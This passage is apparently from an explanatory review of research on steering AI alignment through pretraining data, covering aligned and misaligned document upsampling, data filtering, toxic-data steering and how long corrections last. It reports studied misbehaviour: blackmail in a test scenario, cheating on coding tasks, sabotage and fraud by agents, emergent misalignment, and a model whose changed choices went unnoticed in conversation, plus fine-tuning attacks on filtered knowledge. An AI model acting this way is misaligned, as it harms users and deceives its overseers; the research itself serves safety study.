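Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Doing both reduced the rate to 4% on the main and held-out questions. The misaligned documents had only a small effect on the main questions and none on the held-out ones.

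### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. It consisted of two passes through 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. The safety examples mostly covered refusing dangerous or toxic requests, not AI systems that deceive or seek power.

With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned answer to 34% of the main questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. On the held-out questions, the rates were 31% and 7%. Without the system prompt, the rates on the main questions were 35% and 13%.

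The model trained on misaligned documents ended at 21%, well below the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. But the model's misalignment had already fallen sharply near the start of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

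The team also trained models that saw the documents only late in training. Some saw about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. Others saw the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed half and half with earlier data. The table gives the rates on the main questions, with the system prompt for the post-trained models.

| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
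| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 74% | 43% |

Documents seen late in training changed the base models most, and post-training undid part of that change. Models that saw misaligned documents only late in training remained worse than the baseline, so the 21% result does not justify adding such documents. Each row comes from a single training run. The published error margins cover differences between prompts but not between runs, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

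Adding the aligned documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% for the baseline to 45% with documents throughout training and 47% with late documents. The drop varied by test. With documents throughout, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. With late documents, accuracy on MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. Adding misaligned documents throughout lowered the average to 46%, so the drop probably has little to do with the behaviour the documents describe.

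### Many different documents, not many copies

Tice and colleagues call their method upsampling, though they generated new documents instead of copying existing ones. Language models wrote about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents for each main question, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. The two sets came to about 11 billion tokens, and each model that saw them throughout training used about 5.5 billion. Most documents therefore probably appeared about once.

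The experiment supports one assumption behind the weighting argument, that behaviour depends on the proportions of different content in the training data. It doesn't show that copies would have the same effect. Testing that would have required another model trained on, say, 28 documents per question with 100 copies each.

The documents overlap in meaning, and the formula for effective sample size from Kazdan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each of the 2,671 scenarios counts as one meaning and ρ, the similarity between documents with the same meaning, is 0.1, the 7.5 million aligned documents would be equivalent to about 26,600 unrelated ones, and a tenth as many would be equivalent to about 25,800. This is only an illustration, but it fits the late-training results, where less than a tenth of the text had at least as much effect on the base models. The timing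 also differed, so redundancy may not be the only reason.

The filtered model was trained on some repeated text, because the team removed the text about AI and then refilled the corpus by resampling what remained. Of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, only 453.5 billion were unique. If the draws were random and independent, about 90% of the remaining documents would appear once, 9% twice and under 1% more often. Such light repetition of text unrelated to AI is unlikely to have caused a 14-point drop.

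A more serious problem is that the filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed a lot of text on software, biology and military matters. The ideal comparison would be a model whose developers had replaced the same amount of similar text that wasn't about AI.

### What the questions measure

With two possible answers, a model that guesses will choose the misaligned one half the time. The baseline's 45% is close to that, so it may reflect confusion as much as any tendency to misbehave. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, which means that a model that always picks the first answer also scores 50%. If a model chooses by position on a share b of the questions and picks the misaligned answer at rate m on the rest, its measured rate is

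b/2 + (1 − b) × m

With b = 0.5 and m = 0.4, this is 45%. If filtering removed only the position preference, the rate would fall to 40%. The baseline had the strongest position preference of the models the team compared, so losing that preference could explain some of the gap between 45% and 31%. It can't produce rates as low as 9% or as high as 74%.

The aligned documents also nearly revealed the answers to the main questions, since each question had thousands of documents in which an AI made the right choice. The held-out questions are a better test, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes. In the experiments on rewritten test questions, scores also improved on unused questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks.

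Other models can score well without these documents. With the same system prompt, the ordinary post-trained 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned answer to 8% and 13% of the main questions, respectively. They are more capable and had trained on much more text, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it suggests that a developer with a stronger model might gain much less than 25 points from the documents.

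### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the closest thing to a replication. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the aligned or misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as models trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, their average results did not differ significantly.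 OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. The amount of text may also have been too small.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides such documents in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

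The team then changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to favor the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Those examples contained 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), a tiny fraction of the number in the charter documents. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change.

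The documents were also a weak substitute for examples of the desired behaviour. The team fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested the other two. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when worked examples of the two clauses were removed from the documents. The setting is artificial and most results come from one training run, but as in OpenAI's results, the effects were clear on cases similar to the training material and weaker on less similar ones.

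Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a base model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how it should behave. In a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Stories had worked poorly for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because their models were much less capable or because their stories were mostly about plot and setting.

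The difference from OpenAI's result may come from the documents or from the later training. Kutasov and colleagues used documents that explain principles, while OpenAI reused short scenarios and deliberately left out safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found some support for combining documents with fine-tuning. After models were trained on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave, identical fine-tuning could lead them to different values. Documents therefore seem most useful for shaping how a model interprets ambiguous examples. The experiment with the charter shows that they offer little protection against examples that plainly contradict them.

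### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The evidence for filtering is stronger when the target is knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a keyword list that flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder one, used in midtraining, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and restored the harmless ones. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the filtered data and tested them with questions about related but publicly available science.

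The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no clear loss elsewhere. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier work had defeated post-training safeguards within a few hundred. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

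Filtering can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When a prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Filtering also denies the removed knowledge to legitimate users. Anthropic has studied an alternative that confines such knowledge to separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off.

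O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works better for knowledge than for behaviour. A laboratory technique involves precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work them out. Rudeness and deception need no special facts, and a model can learn to imitate them from novels, court reports and ordinary arguments. This explanation is a hypothesis. The drop from 45% to 31% after Tice and colleagues removed text about AI suggests that filtering can have some effect on behaviour too.

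### The case for keeping some bad data

Removing bad examples can even make later correction harder. Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, explain this through the way a model represents concepts. A model stores many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. For concept i with direction vᵢ, they define entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

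Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

The concepts' directions have length one, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means that two concepts share a line. Steering a model away from toxicity shifts its activations along the toxicity direction. If another concept's direction overlaps with that one by 0.8, the activations also shift 80% as far along it, and the model may lose an ability unrelated to toxicity. In a tiny test model, concepts that were rare in training overlapped more with other concepts, and adding examples of the rare concepts reduced the overlap.

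The main experiment added varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to a fixed amount of clean web text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, for prompts about demographic groups.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% of training data from 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
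| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left the two models with almost the same loss on ordinary text (2.63 and 2.65). Strong steering produced the score of 2.6, but it also raised the loss considerably, to 2.88 for the clean model and 3.23 for the model trained with 4chan data. Supervised fine-tuning benefited very little from the toxic data. Steering became less effective again when more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

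The best share could be quite different for another model or behaviour, because these models trained on at most 26 billion tokens and toxicity is easier to recognize from wording than deception is. The result also applies to varied examples, since a thousand copies of one abusive post would teach a model little about the many forms abuse can take.

Bad examples can be kept in the training data but modified. Many of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues describe a tempting harmful action and then explain why the AI rejected it. The model still learns what the harmful action looks like, but in a context that favors the alternative.

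### How long a correction lasts

No method has reliably produced lasting changes in behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment stayed near its level after post-training. But when they fine-tuned the models on harmful advice, all four developed emergent misalignment, including the one trained on aligned documents.

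Anyone who trains the model further on conflicting examples can undo corrections made by fine-tuning or preference training. Early stopping prevents only the misalignment that a particular fine-tuning run would cause, and the problem can return if the developer later resumes training on the same data.

When the goal is to remove knowledge, filtering the training data lasts longer than post-training because an attacker has to supply what the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used in their attack, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to build. This durability helps most with open-weight models.

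### Cost and speed of correction

Changing the pretraining data is slow because the developer has to train the model again. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000, and frontier models are far larger. Filtering the data adds little computation. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% as much for filtering as for training, although the filtering occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half.

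Adding documents late is much quicker than adding them earlier. The extra stage after midtraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the earlier training, and a developer can apply it to an existing base model. But the developer then has to repeat post-training, since this stage comes before it.

Fine-tuning is usually the fastest way to fix a known problem, if the examples are good. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 million tokens of examples in which the model behaved well in scenarios similar to their tests. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same result with just 3 million tokens of different examples, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice.

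Preference training needs pairs of better and worse responses, and the developer has to be right about which responses are better. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples with the scoring model from their preference training, but this worked even less well than selecting them with a simple check that the model had behaved properly. Early stopping takes almost no extra work if the developer has saved earlier versions of the model, but the model may not fully learn the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

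### Failures that nobody foresaw

Correcting a known failure may leave similar ones in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Training on a test also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then little evidence of good behaviour in other situations. The training on advice did better on a broader assessment, which suggests that explaining reasons generalizes more widely than demonstrating the right action.

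*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Developers can respond quickly to such discoveries with post-training. Anthropic has tested automated research agents that devised fixes for ten alignment failures, but it did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks.

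In principle, documents about an AI's character could guide its behaviour in situations nobody has listed, but the results so far support this only in part. Aligned documents helped on held-out questions. They had no consistent effect on OpenAI's agent tests and did not reliably teach rules that had not been demonstrated. Filtering is similarly limited because it removes only topics a developer thought to filter out.

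### Where deduplication fits

Deduplication removes copies of a text regardless of what behaviour the text encourages. If the same story about a murderous robot appears on 500 sites, deduplication removes 499 of the copies, but it would not remove any of 500 different stories about murderous robots.

Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline. Its web text had already been deduplicated, but removing text about AI still changed the model's answers, so deduplication had not eliminated that text's influence. Deduplication may have reduced the influence of a few widely copied articles, but neither team trained a model on the original text with all its copies, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

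Deduplication could also undo a deliberate correction by removing the machine-written documents added to make it. Exact matching and MinHash would probably keep most of these documents, because their wording differs. A method that compares meaning might delete many of them, since thousands describe the same scenario. A developer who uses such a method can avoid this by deduplicating the web text before adding the documents.
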